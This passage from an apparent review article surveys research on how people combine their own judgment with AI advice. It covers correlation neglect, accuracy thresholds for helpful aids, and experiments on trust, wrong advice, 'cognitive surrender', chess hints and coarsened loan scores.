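The 2.6 is the sum of 1, for the AI's own variation, and twice the overlap. As the AI's capability increases, her accuracy first falls slightly below its level without AI, then rises above it. Without AI, r is 1/√2, or 0.707, and her accuracy is 76.0%. With an AI of capability 0.25, r is 1.25/√3.3, or 0.688, and her accuracy is 75.4%. At capability 0.5, r is 1.5/√4.6, or 0.699, and her accuracy is 75.8%. At capability 1, r is 2/√7.2, or 0.745, and her accuracy is 77.2%.

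With a trust weight of 0.3, the top line becomes 1 + 0.3A and the 2.6 becomes 0.3 × (0.3 + 1.6), or 0.57. The dip disappears:

| AI capability | AI alone | Neglect, full trust | Neglect, trust weight 0.3 | Correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.25 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 75.8% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 77.2% | 76.8% | 77.2% |
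| 1.25 | 78.5% | 78.0% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

If she fully trusts the AI, its capability must be at least 0.6 (right 71% of the time) for her to match her unaided accuracy. Above 1.16 (right 78% of the time), the AI is more accurate alone than with her. The table stops at 1.25 because at that point the AI has all her cues.

Here, overlap in evidence lowers joint accuracy much more than double-counting does. An equally capable person and AI reach 84% accuracy together when they share no evidence, but only 77.2% with an overlap of 0.8, even if the person weighs everything correctly. Kong and colleagues therefore recommend training AIs to supply what people miss.

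### When a stronger AI lowers accuracy

In the example, accuracy falls until the AI's capability reaches about 0.23, and then starts to rise. Below that point, a slightly better AI gives her more evidence to double-count and too little new evidence to make up for it. In general, a stronger AI lowers the accuracy of a person with complete neglect only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2 and the AI's capability is below:

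H(β + 2λ − 2) / (β(β + 2λ))

High overlap alone is not enough, because the overlap must also stay the same as the AI improves. In the example, improving the AI lowers her accuracy only while the AI is right less than about 63% of the time. Between capabilities of 0.23 and 0.6, she is still less accurate with the AI than alone, but each improvement in the AI reduces the harm.

Unless their evidence overlaps completely, the impairment threshold is below the person's own capability. An AI at least as capable as she is cannot impair her through double-counting, however much she trusts it.

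The loss of accuracy from double-counting is also small. With full trust, it is at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. An experimenter would need about 80,000 independent decisions in each of two groups to detect the 0.6-point drop in the example. Larger losses require overtrust. If the person in the example gave the AI with a capability of 0.25 three times its proper weight, her accuracy would fall to 72.1%. If AI help lowers people's accuracy by five or ten points in an experiment, something other than double-counting must therefore be involved.

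### When undertrust protects

Accuracy on a yes-or-no decision depends only on the ratio of the two weights, since doubling both leaves every answer unchanged. A person who neglects the overlap can therefore decide as well as one who allows for it, provided that her trust weight is

H(1 − λ) / (H − λA)

Accuracy plotted against trust peaks at this weight, much like the inverse-U curve for reliance. In the example, the best weight is 0.25 for an AI with a capability of 0.25, 0.33 for one with a capability of 0.5, and 1 for an AI as capable as she is. Some undertrust therefore helps a person with complete neglect whenever she shares evidence with a less capable AI. If the AI is more capable than she is, she should give it more than full weight.

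Too much distrust can still reduce accuracy. Lowering the trust weight from 1 to 0.3 reduces accuracy by 0.4 points at a capability of 1 and by 0.9 points at a capability of 1.25.

The trust weight that makes her answers most accurate can still leave her overconfident. When she and the AI are equally capable and the overlap is 0.8, full trust gives her the best possible accuracy, but her total score is 1.8 times too large, so she will be 92% confident when the evidence justifies 80%. This matters if a colleague uses her confidence to decide whether to order another test.

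### Do people count shared evidence twice?

The best-known experiment on correlation neglect, reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), did not involve AI. It asked people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container from the reports of four equally reliable computers. In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw these numbers. Another group saw 12, followed by the average of 12 and each of the other estimates (10.5, 11 and 6). People who recognised that every number included the 12 could recover the original estimates and reach 7.75, while those who averaged the numbers they saw got 9.88.

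The 47 people who saw the averages had a median score of 0.68 on a scale from 0 (no neglect) to 1 (complete neglect). Most scored near 0 or 1. But when Enke and Zimmermann reduced the problem to two pieces of information, the median fell to zero.

This is a difficulty for the two MIT papers, because a person with one AI has only two opinions to combine. But the participants had been told exactly how the numbers were produced, and doctors are rarely told that much about an AI they use. Radiologists do seem to treat AI predictions as independent of their own reading.

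People may not follow the additive rule. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people estimated the probability that someone in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. They changed their estimates most when they were almost certain and the AI contradicted them. If they had been adding log-likelihood ratios, they should have changed them most when they were near 50%. Two other rules predicted their answers better than the additive rule did.

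Kovach and colleagues also found that once people were about 62% sure that someone was over 21, the AI's agreement no longer changed their confidence on average. People who double-counted agreement should have become more confident. However, this AI gave only a verdict, whereas Kong and colleagues assume in their model that the AI conveys how strong its evidence is. They call their rule a substantial simplification.

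### A test with two chatbots

Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). Chang and colleagues recruited workers on the online platform Prolific and gave them multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics or moral reasoning. Each worker could consult one of two chatbots, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some had to answer each question themselves before consulting the chatbot. After consulting it, these workers corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

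Kong and colleagues could use only 315 of the 643 workers in the released data, because they needed workers who had answered first and conversations in which the chatbot had committed to an answer. In these cases, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. This probably overstates the usual benefit, because the analysis leaves out the 685 of 2,884 cases in which the chatbot gave no definite answer. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which people working with GPT-4o got a question wrong that it always solved alone, and found that GPT-4o never gave a clear answer in 43% of them.

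Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone, which puts them in the automation region. Workers with Llama were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone. That difference could easily be due to chance, so these workers were on the border between complementarity and automation. Workers responded to right advice in almost the same way whichever chatbot gave it, and likewise to wrong advice. Most of the difference between the two groups' gains came from GPT-4o being right more often.

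Kong and colleagues assigned these regions by comparing measured accuracies rather than calculating the thresholds. Their accuracy formula fits the chatbots only roughly, predicting 84% for GPT-4o alone and 82% for Llama. The data therefore show that the regions can describe real results, but not that the boundaries fall where the model predicts.

The estimated trust weight was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of its ideal weight. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values between 0.22 and 0.37. Some of this apparent undertrust may be due to workers having too little information. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the chatbot got a question right in about 50 attempts, but a worker saw only one conversation and could not know whether the chatbot usually got that question right.

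**Awareness.** When people give a single AI's advice a low weight, they could either distrust it or be allowing for overlap between its evidence and their own. Kong and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing the chatbots, since someone who allows for overlap should give less weight to the AI that shares more of their evidence. One method estimated awareness, the extent to which people allow for overlap, at 0.315, and another at 1, the maximum. The data rule out complete neglect of overlap but don't narrow the estimate much further. The methods also gave different results for which chatbot shared more evidence with the workers. Kong and colleagues' preferred method estimates overlap at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. By subject, it estimates overlap at about 0.20 in mathematics and zero in moral reasoning.

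Kong and colleagues estimated the gain from calibration by simulating a rule for settling disagreements between workers and a chatbot. The rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the chatbot's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, whereas workers had followed it in 70%. The rule raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points to 87.7%, slightly below what workers would have achieved by always copying GPT-4o. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers, who, unlike the rule, could read the chatbot's reasoning and sometimes spot a mistake.

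The experiment does not test the model's most surprising predictions. At a trust weight of 0.285, double-counting can impair a person who completely neglects the overlap only if the overlap exceeds 0.86, far above any of the estimates. Both chatbots also date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. If people gave today's chatbots as little weight, the model implies they would be even further into the automation region.

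## Experiments that vary how often the AI is right

In the models above, how accurate an AI must be to help depends on the person and the task. Research on automation in cockpits and control rooms, however, led Wickens and Dixon to conclude in 2007 that an aid is likely to be worse than none if it is right less than about 70% of the time. Experiments that vary an AI's accuracy test this claim and measure how much the AI's errors harm people's decisions.

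### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance from 16 studies whose participants knew the aid could make mistakes. A comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2, where a study tested several levels of reliability. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, the share of cases it got right. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

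Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was considering wider use of a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. They dropped studies without a proper baseline and measured the size of each effect, since statistical significance depends partly on how many people a study tested. They estimated the crossing point at 65% from 34 comparisons in 12 studies, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two studies found any negative effects, and both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks. Without those two studies, the crossing point can't be estimated.

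The individual results vary too much for a single threshold to hold across tasks. Aids that were right 67% of the time improved people's performance by about three standard deviations in an artificial visual search, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation among air traffic controllers. An aid that was right 80% of the time slightly worsened the performance of people operating a simulated drone. In both studies with negative effects, the aid was for a secondary task that people did while flying, so a false alarm could interrupt their other work.

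The type of error also matters. In one of those two studies, an aid that was right 60% of the time lowered performance by more than two standard deviations when its errors were false alarms. When its errors were misses, one measure of performance fell by one standard deviation and another rose slightly. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found the opposite pattern among student pilots. Their alerts were right 75% of the time in both of their experiments, but pilots did better with four false alarms for every miss than with equal numbers of each.

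An aid's measured reliability depends on which cases researchers count. The aircraft tool was above the 65% threshold when Rein and colleagues counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, and below it when they counted none of them. The same aid can help a novice but worsen an expert's performance, because an aid must be more reliable to help an expert.

An unreliable aid does harm only if people keep using it. Wickens and Colcombe note that people rely less on an aid as it gets worse, but may still follow it when they would do better to ignore it.

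### Noisy images

An AI that is less accurate than the person can still help. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 132 people sort distorted images into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Each person worked with one of three AIs: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. People saw the AI's advice beside the image for 48 images, then worked without it for 16, and repeated this pattern through 256 images. Their accuracy on the images without advice is the unaided baseline.

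All three AIs raised accuracy, and better AIs raised it more. With the weakest AI, people achieved complementarity and came close to the theoretical ceiling, which is the accuracy they would reach if an image counted as correct whenever either the person or the AI got it right. Wrong advice probably did little harm because most people can recognize a clear picture of a dog even when the AI calls it an oven, and they would have gotten few of the noisiest images right without the AI.

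The display may also have helped. It shaded each category green, darker for those the AI rated more likely, so when the AI's confidence was low, several categories were shaded faintly. People could use this to decide when to ignore the AI. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three other reasons for the good results: people are experts at recognising everyday objects, rating their own confidence made them deliberate, and feedback after every image taught them how good the AI was. The researchers varied none of these, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

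Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers tested the shading in a second experiment, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023). This time 135 people answered first and then saw either the shaded categories or only the AI's top choice. The weakest AI helped both groups, so its help did not depend on the shading. Compared with showing only the top choice, the shading lowered the odds of a right final answer by 23% with the weakest AI and raised them by 14% with the best. For someone who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, that means dropping to about 70% or rising to about 77%.

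The shading also made people change their answers more often with the weakest AI and less often with the best. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the weakest AI's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. The size of these effects is uncertain because each combination of AI and display had only 20 to 24 people and the analysis adjusted only for how noisy the images were.

### Lie detection with good and bad advisers

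Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, found a case in which AI assistance did impair human decisions. They used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is honest. Participants read five transcripts and earned money for identifying the honest contestant. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own or switch to the AI's.

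The researchers had collected GPT-4's guesses on 132 transcripts. They mixed right and wrong guesses to create advisers that were right on one, two or three of the five transcripts. Only some participants learned how accurate their adviser was.

When participants didn't know the adviser's accuracy, the 20% adviser made their answers significantly less accurate than their own first guesses. Telling them its accuracy prevented this loss. The 40% adviser made no significant difference either way. The 60% adviser raised accuracy whether or not participants knew how accurate it was, even though it falls short of the 70% threshold. With three contestants, random guessing is right only a third of the time, so an adviser that is right 60% of the time can still help a lot.

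Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how good they expected the AI to be. In their view, participants relied too much on the weaker advisers because they expected those advisers to be better than they were. The 60% adviser roughly matched expectations, so disclosing its accuracy changed little. This fits the model of Amin and colleagues, in which a weak AI harms only people who misuse its advice.

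Each of the three advisers was paired with a different set of transcripts, which makes the advisers hard to compare. Participants' own guesses were worse than chance on the 20% adviser's transcripts and better than chance on the other two sets. Comparing first and final guesses avoids this problem because it uses the same people and transcripts.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Someone who expected the same failure rates on the new diagrams and wanted to maximise her average winnings would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents.

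Participants had to write the AI's instructions themselves, and doubts about how well they had done so may have lowered their bids. But if those doubts had cut every bid by 40%, the bids would still have fallen from 27 cents to 15. People therefore seem to have reacted too little to the difference between a good AI and a bad one. The experiment measured only their willingness to use the AI, not the accuracy of their decisions.

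### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues asked people questions about films and also let them decline to answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants each faced six questions about small visual details, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The AI, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time.

In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult the AI declined 3% of the time. The 44% is the highest of the five baseline rates. When people also had to rate their confidence, only 17% of unaided responses were "I don't know", perhaps because the rating encouraged them to guess. In the third experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Across all the groups without financial incentives, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%.

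Measuring only accuracy understates the harm, because "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer. In the fourth experiment, unpaid participants without AI got 28% of the questions right and 40% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Those with AI got 11% right and 87% wrong.

Marcoccia and colleagues also tried paying people ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten cents for each wrong one, with no reward or penalty for answering "I don't know." In the fourth experiment, these incentives raised the share of "I don't know" responses among people with AI from 2% to 8%, and their accuracy from 11% to 16%. Paid participants without AI answered "I don't know" 41% of the time and were right 27% of the time. As a result, paid participants with AI lost about six cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for those without it.

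Incentives increased "I don't know" answers by a similar amount with and without AI, although the researchers had predicted a smaller effect with AI. The increase was far too small to undo the drop caused by the AI. In the fourth experiment, paid participants consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. The AI also harmed accuracy when people didn't choose to ask for help. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and unpaid participants' accuracy fell from 27% to 7%.

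### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time, and the tempting wrong answer with a short explanation the rest of the time. Its errors were assigned at random, so they did not cluster on the hard puzzles.

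In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without AI were right 45.8% of the time. People with access to the AI were right 71.0% of the time when the AI was right and 31.5% of the time when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time, so they only weakly distinguished between the two. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without AI.

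People with an AI that was wrong half the time were still slightly more accurate than people without one, since the average of 71.0% with right advice and 31.5% with wrong advice is about 51%. By the break-even formula, the AI needed to be right only about 36% of the time for people to do as well with it as without it. Right advice raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. People without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, which left more room for accuracy to rise than to fall.

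The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure lowered accuracy both with AI (from 51.9% to 38.9%) and without it (from 46.9% to 32.6%), but people were still more accurate with the AI.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and their accuracy with AI was 63.3% instead of 49.6%. But incentives and feedback helped even more on the puzzles without AI, where accuracy was 64.2% instead of 42.4%. On average, these participants gained nothing from an AI that was wrong half the time. For them to do as well with the AI as without it, it would have had to be right about 53% of the time, compared with 31% for the others. Both break-even figures are rough because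 each participant solved only one puzzle without AI. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this behaviour. Shaw and Nave count a case as surrender if the person consulted the AI when it was wrong and gave its answer, which happened in 73% of the cases where people consulted a wrong AI. They did not observe how carefully people had thought about the answer, so the 73% includes anyone who studied the AI's explanation and found it convincing. People also chose when to open the chat, and may have done so mostly when they had no answer of their own to give up.

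### When an AI gets worse

People may also get used to a good AI that then gets worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a "stress test" that compares people's performance before and after the AI fails, and applies it to data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants.

In one of these studies, people chose chess moves with help from an AI. For one group, the AI was right 80% of the time for 20 trials and then 20% of the time for the last ten. Their accuracy was 69.6% in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. Liu divides each of the later figures by the first and averages the results, finding that people kept about 39% of their earlier accuracy. Only four of the 48 participants in the individual analysis regained 90% of their own earlier accuracy.

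Participants' first answers, given before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop, so the advice was responsible. However, the starting accuracy of 69.6% was measured with a good AI, and losing its advice would have lowered accuracy even if people had ignored the bad advice completely. Only a comparison with their unaided accuracy would show how much of the fall came from the bad advice itself. Ten trials are also too few to tell whether people would have continued to recover.

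Liu takes studies in which the AI made occasional mistakes and compares people's first and final answers on the cases where its advice was wrong. In a study of 244 people judging art, accuracy on these cases fell from 51.2% to 34.0%, a much larger drop than the seven points Küper and colleagues found among dermatologists. In a trip-planning study, it fell only from 47.3% to 45.7%.

Resisting wrong advice is not always a sign of good judgment. In the art study, people who were more accurate when the AI was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Many of them were probably just following the AI less. Liu therefore recommends reporting both how much people benefit from right advice and how well they resist wrong advice.

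The last of the five studies tested a tutorial for people doing logic problems. The tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance judge it better, but Liu found no improvement in their accuracy when the advice was wrong. The estimated effect was a loss of 1.4 points, with an interval from a loss of 8.9 to a gain of 6.0, so a modest benefit is still possible. Liu developed the method while looking at these datasets, so new experiments would test it more fairly.

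### Wrong advice and typical use

Marcoccia and colleagues also asked three stronger AIs (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) their film questions. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone using one of them to answer the same six questions might well have done better than alone. That possibility is the main objection to experiments that choose questions, or plant instructions, to make an AI fail.

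Marcoccia and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that following a good AI is sensible, so researchers can't easily tell whether people who do so are careless. Wrong advice removes this ambiguity. The defence works if the aim is to measure how people react to errors, and these reactions vary widely between tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Loss in points |
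|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 47.3% | 45.7% | 1.6 |
| Skin lesions | 51.0% | 43.9% | 7.1 |
| Puzzles | 45.8% | 31.5% | 14.3 |
| Art | 51.2% | 34.0% | 17.2 |
| Film details | 27.5% | 9.2% | 18.3 |

The first column shows separate groups without AI for the puzzles and film details, and people's own first answers for the other tasks.

The film experiments did not measure how much right advice improves accuracy, which is also needed to work out the net effect. Suppose right advice would have brought accuracy to 90%, with the other 10% of answers wrong. For the unpaid groups in the fourth experiment, an AI would then raise accuracy if it was right more than about 22% of the time. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one and "I don't know" scores zero, the AI would have to be right more than about 41% of the time to raise the average score. Becoming less willing to say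 "I don't know" therefore matters most where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as it may be in medicine.

This calculation assumes that people react to each error the same way, however common errors are. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the AI is usually right. A long run of good advice gives people little reason to check, so each error could do more damage when errors are rare. If errors are frequent and people get feedback, they may learn to reject bad advice, as some did in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which would reduce the damage from each error.

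Planted errors may also differ from the ones an AI makes by itself. In the lie-detection experiment, people working without the AI did worst on the transcripts where it was mostly wrong. If an AI fails mainly on cases that are also hard for people, people would get fewer of those cases right without it, so they have less accuracy to lose, but they are also less likely to notice its mistakes. Shaw and Nave spread the errors evenly over easy and hard puzzles, so the break-even point of 36% in their first experiment could be higher or lower for an AI that makes its own mistakes.

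## Experiments that vary how much the AI does

In most of the experiments above, the AI gave people a complete answer. It could also do less, such as flagging cases that deserve a closer look, or more, such as deciding some cases on its own. Engineers faced this choice long before chatbots, because the work of running an aircraft or a power station can be divided between people and machines in many ways.

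### The four stages of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages. A machine can gather information, as a radar does. It can analyse that information, for example by predicting that two aircraft will come too close. It can choose what to do, such as telling one pilot to climb, and it can act, by making the aircraft climb. A machine can also do more or less of the work within a stage. For example, a tool that lists five possible actions leaves more to the pilot than one that suggests a single action. The degree of automation is higher when the machine takes over later stages or does more within a stage.

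Most AI decision aids stop at or before the third stage, since a person makes the final decision. Marking a suspicious spot on a scan belongs to the early stages, estimating the probability of cancer is part of analysis, and recommending a biopsy is part of choosing.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation tended to reduce workload and improved performance as long as the machine worked, but it worsened performance when the machine failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. People with more automation also knew less about what was going on. These harms were most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action.

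Onnasch and colleagues summarised the results by statistical significance, so the analysis gives the direction of these effects but not their size in points of accuracy. A failure in a control room also differs from wrong advice. An operator may suddenly have to take over a process she has not been following, whereas a doctor who gets a wrong recommendation still has the scan in front of her.

### An objection from complex work

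In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that the predicted trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure holds outside simplified laboratory tasks. They tested professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear control room and did not find the trade-off.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that the simulation study had used an unsuitable kind of automation, measured the operators' awareness badly and perhaps tested too few people. They also pointed out that it did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

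The missing measure is the most serious of these problems because the simulation could measure only one side of the trade-off. Still, the reply defends the effect against one study and adds no evidence that it occurs in real control rooms. It is still unclear whether the effect occurs among professionals doing complex work.

### When more help is worth it

The break-even formula shows why the best level of assistance should depend on the AI's accuracy. More complete help usually increases both the gain from right advice, G, and the loss from wrong advice, L. Moving up a level is worthwhile when the AI's accuracy k satisfies:

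k > extra L / (extra G + extra L)

Take a person who is right 70% of the time unaided. Suppose that evidence without a verdict raises her accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 10 when it is wrong. A verdict raises it by 25 points and lowers it by 40. The verdict therefore adds 15 points to the gain and 30 to the loss, and it beats the evidence only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time:

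| AI accuracy | No help | Evidence only | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 70% | 72% | 69% |
| 80% | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| 90% | 70% | 78% | 88.5% |

In this example, the middle level is best when the AI is right between 50% and 67% of the time. Under other assumptions, it can be the worst. If misleading evidence lowered her accuracy by 25 points instead of 10, and the AI was right 65% of the time, she would be right about 68% of the time with evidence, 70% with no help and 72% with a verdict. We therefore can't tell from the formula whether a middle level is best, and an experiment with a single AI can show this only for AIs of about the same accuracy.

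### Hints and best moves in chess

In *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared full answers from an AI with hints that a decision matters, which are close to the least help an AI can offer. They recruited about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, the AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them only that those moments were important, and they had to find the move themselves. In the rest, they had no help.

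Players did better when they were shown the best move or given a hint than when they had no help. At the critical moments, seeing the best move helped more than a hint. On the moves that followed, however, players who had just seen the best move made more mistakes and took longer to decide, while those who had received a hint played better. Over-reliance on wrong advice can't explain this, because the advice was almost always right.

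Poulidis and colleagues call it the "uncharted waters" effect. They think that the answer interrupted the players' own thinking and reduced their effort, which left them unprepared for the next position. One player told them: "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating", a comment that appears in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*

A chess engine recommends the move that is best if the player continues perfectly, but many players can't, so the recommendation may itself be part of the problem. Suppose that sacrificing a knight wins by force if the player finds the next four moves, which she would do 40% of the time. If a quieter move would win 55% of her games, she should play that instead. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues propose that an AI should take the person's likely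 follow-up into account when choosing what to recommend.

If players think too little, the AI should give hints, but if it leads them into positions they can't handle, it should recommend easier moves. The slower play after a recommendation fits both explanations, since a player may need extra time because the position is strange to her or because she skipped the calculation a move earlier. Looking only at recommended moves that players would have found themselves could help to tell the explanations apart. These moves lead to the same position with or without the AI, so any worse play afterwards must come from the players' thinking.

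Hints also take more skill to use. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of the best move from the hint alone, because they can usually find a strong move once they know there is one. Novices got less. The relative benefit of hints and best moves may also change over a longer period. In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a 12-week study, students who received only hints improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those who could also ask for the best move.

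The experiment tested two levels of help and an unaided baseline, but only with an excellent AI. Hints from a poor AI would waste the player's time on unimportant positions, though they would not suggest bad moves.

### Evidence, verdicts and counter-arguments

The next level of help after a hint is evidence about each possible answer, which some tools also give people who rate the outputs of AI systems. *Beyond Recommender*, the 2024 comparison of AI roles, tested this kind of help with 140 people and two AIs. Participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. In a pilot study, people were right about 80% of the time. One AI was right on 65% of the items and the other on 90%, and participants knew what accuracy to expect. They answered first, then saw the AI's contribution and could revise their answer.

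As a recommender, the AI named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. As an analyser, it highlighted the words for and against every category and marked the two most likely ones, but did not choose between them. As a devil's advocate, it showed only evidence against the participant's first answer, even when its own prediction matched that answer, and suggested another category to consider.

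With the AI that was right 90% of the time, participants were more accurate with the recommender than with either of the other roles. With the AI that was right 65% of the time, they were most accurate with the analyser, but only its lead over the devil's advocate was statistically significant. The break-even formula predicts this order, since the better AI was more accurate than the participants and the worse one was less accurate. It remains uncertain whether the weaker AI's evidence (the analyser) led to better decisions than its verdict (the recommender), because each group had only a little over 20 people.

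The cases in which the weak AI was wrong explain its results. When participants started with the right answer, they did better with the analyser or the devil's advocate than with the recommender. Both also helped more than the recommender when the participant and the AI were both wrong at first, because a recommender that repeats a person's mistake gives her no reason to reconsider.

The devil's advocate does about as much work as the analyser but uses it to oppose the person, so it doesn't fit on a scale of how much the AI does. The experiment therefore tested only two levels of help. It had no separate unaided group, so participants' first answers are the only baseline. The results support a ranking of the roles better than any conclusion about impairment.

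The AIs are also dated. Both were small text classifiers, and the evidence they gave was a set of words that had pushed them towards or away from a category. A current model could explain in sentences why an item about a film studio's takeover belongs under business, which might make the evidence more useful, or more persuasive when it is wrong.

People also did better with more AI help in Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, a task the AI did far more accurately than people. Examples and highlighted words alone helped slightly, the AI's prediction helped more, and the prediction together with a statement of the AI's high accuracy helped most.

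### A loan score reduced to yes or no

An AI can also analyse a case fully and report the result in more or less detail. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience to approve or deny real applications whose outcomes were known. Each specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions and earned ten cents for every correct decision. In one condition they saw only the application, and in another they also saw the AI's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the applicant would repay on time. In the other three, they were told only whether that estimate was above or below a cutoff of 30, 50 or 70.

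| What the specialist saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Full score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

Specialists did better with the cutoff at 50 than with the full score or with no AI, although the cutoff gave them less information than the full score did. The full score's two-point lead over no AI could easily be due to chance.

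Less information can help people who misuse it. The specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. If an applicant looked poor to them and the AI's score was 55, many would deny the loan. When they saw only a "yes" or "no" with the cutoff at 50, scores of 55 and 95 both appeared as "yes". Specialists gave that "yes" more weight than they would have given a 55, so they approved more of the marginal applicants, who were more likely to repay than not.

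The cutoff has to be in the right place for the same reason. Correct approvals and correct denials earned the same bonus, so the best rule was to approve anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. A cutoff of 70 puts applicants with a 60% chance into the "no" group, which makes them look worse than they are. Specialists allowed for this to some extent, since they denied fewer applicants after a "no" when the cutoff was higher. In a real bank, where a default usually costs more than a lost customer, the best cutoff would be above 50.

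Accuracy with the cutoff at 70 was 1.2 points below the unaided baseline, but this is weak evidence that the AI made the specialists less accurate. The difference could easily be due to chance, and each condition used a different random set of applications. After Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for which applications the specialists had seen, the gap shrank to about 0.1 points.

The cutoff at 50 moves the AI up from the analysis stage of automation to the choice stage. Its message was formally a fact about a score, but because the bonuses were equal, it amounted to "approve" or "deny". The result may therefore reflect the effect of recommendations as much as the effect of coarse information.

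The specialists would have scored 82% by following the AI every time. The AI had all the information they had, and their own reading of an application added nothing to its score as a predictor of repayment. Overriding the AI because of that reading therefore lowered accuracy on average, and anything that made specialists follow the AI more closely was bound to help. A loan officer who had met the applicant might have information that the AI lacked, and pushing her to follow the AI could then make her decisions less accurate.

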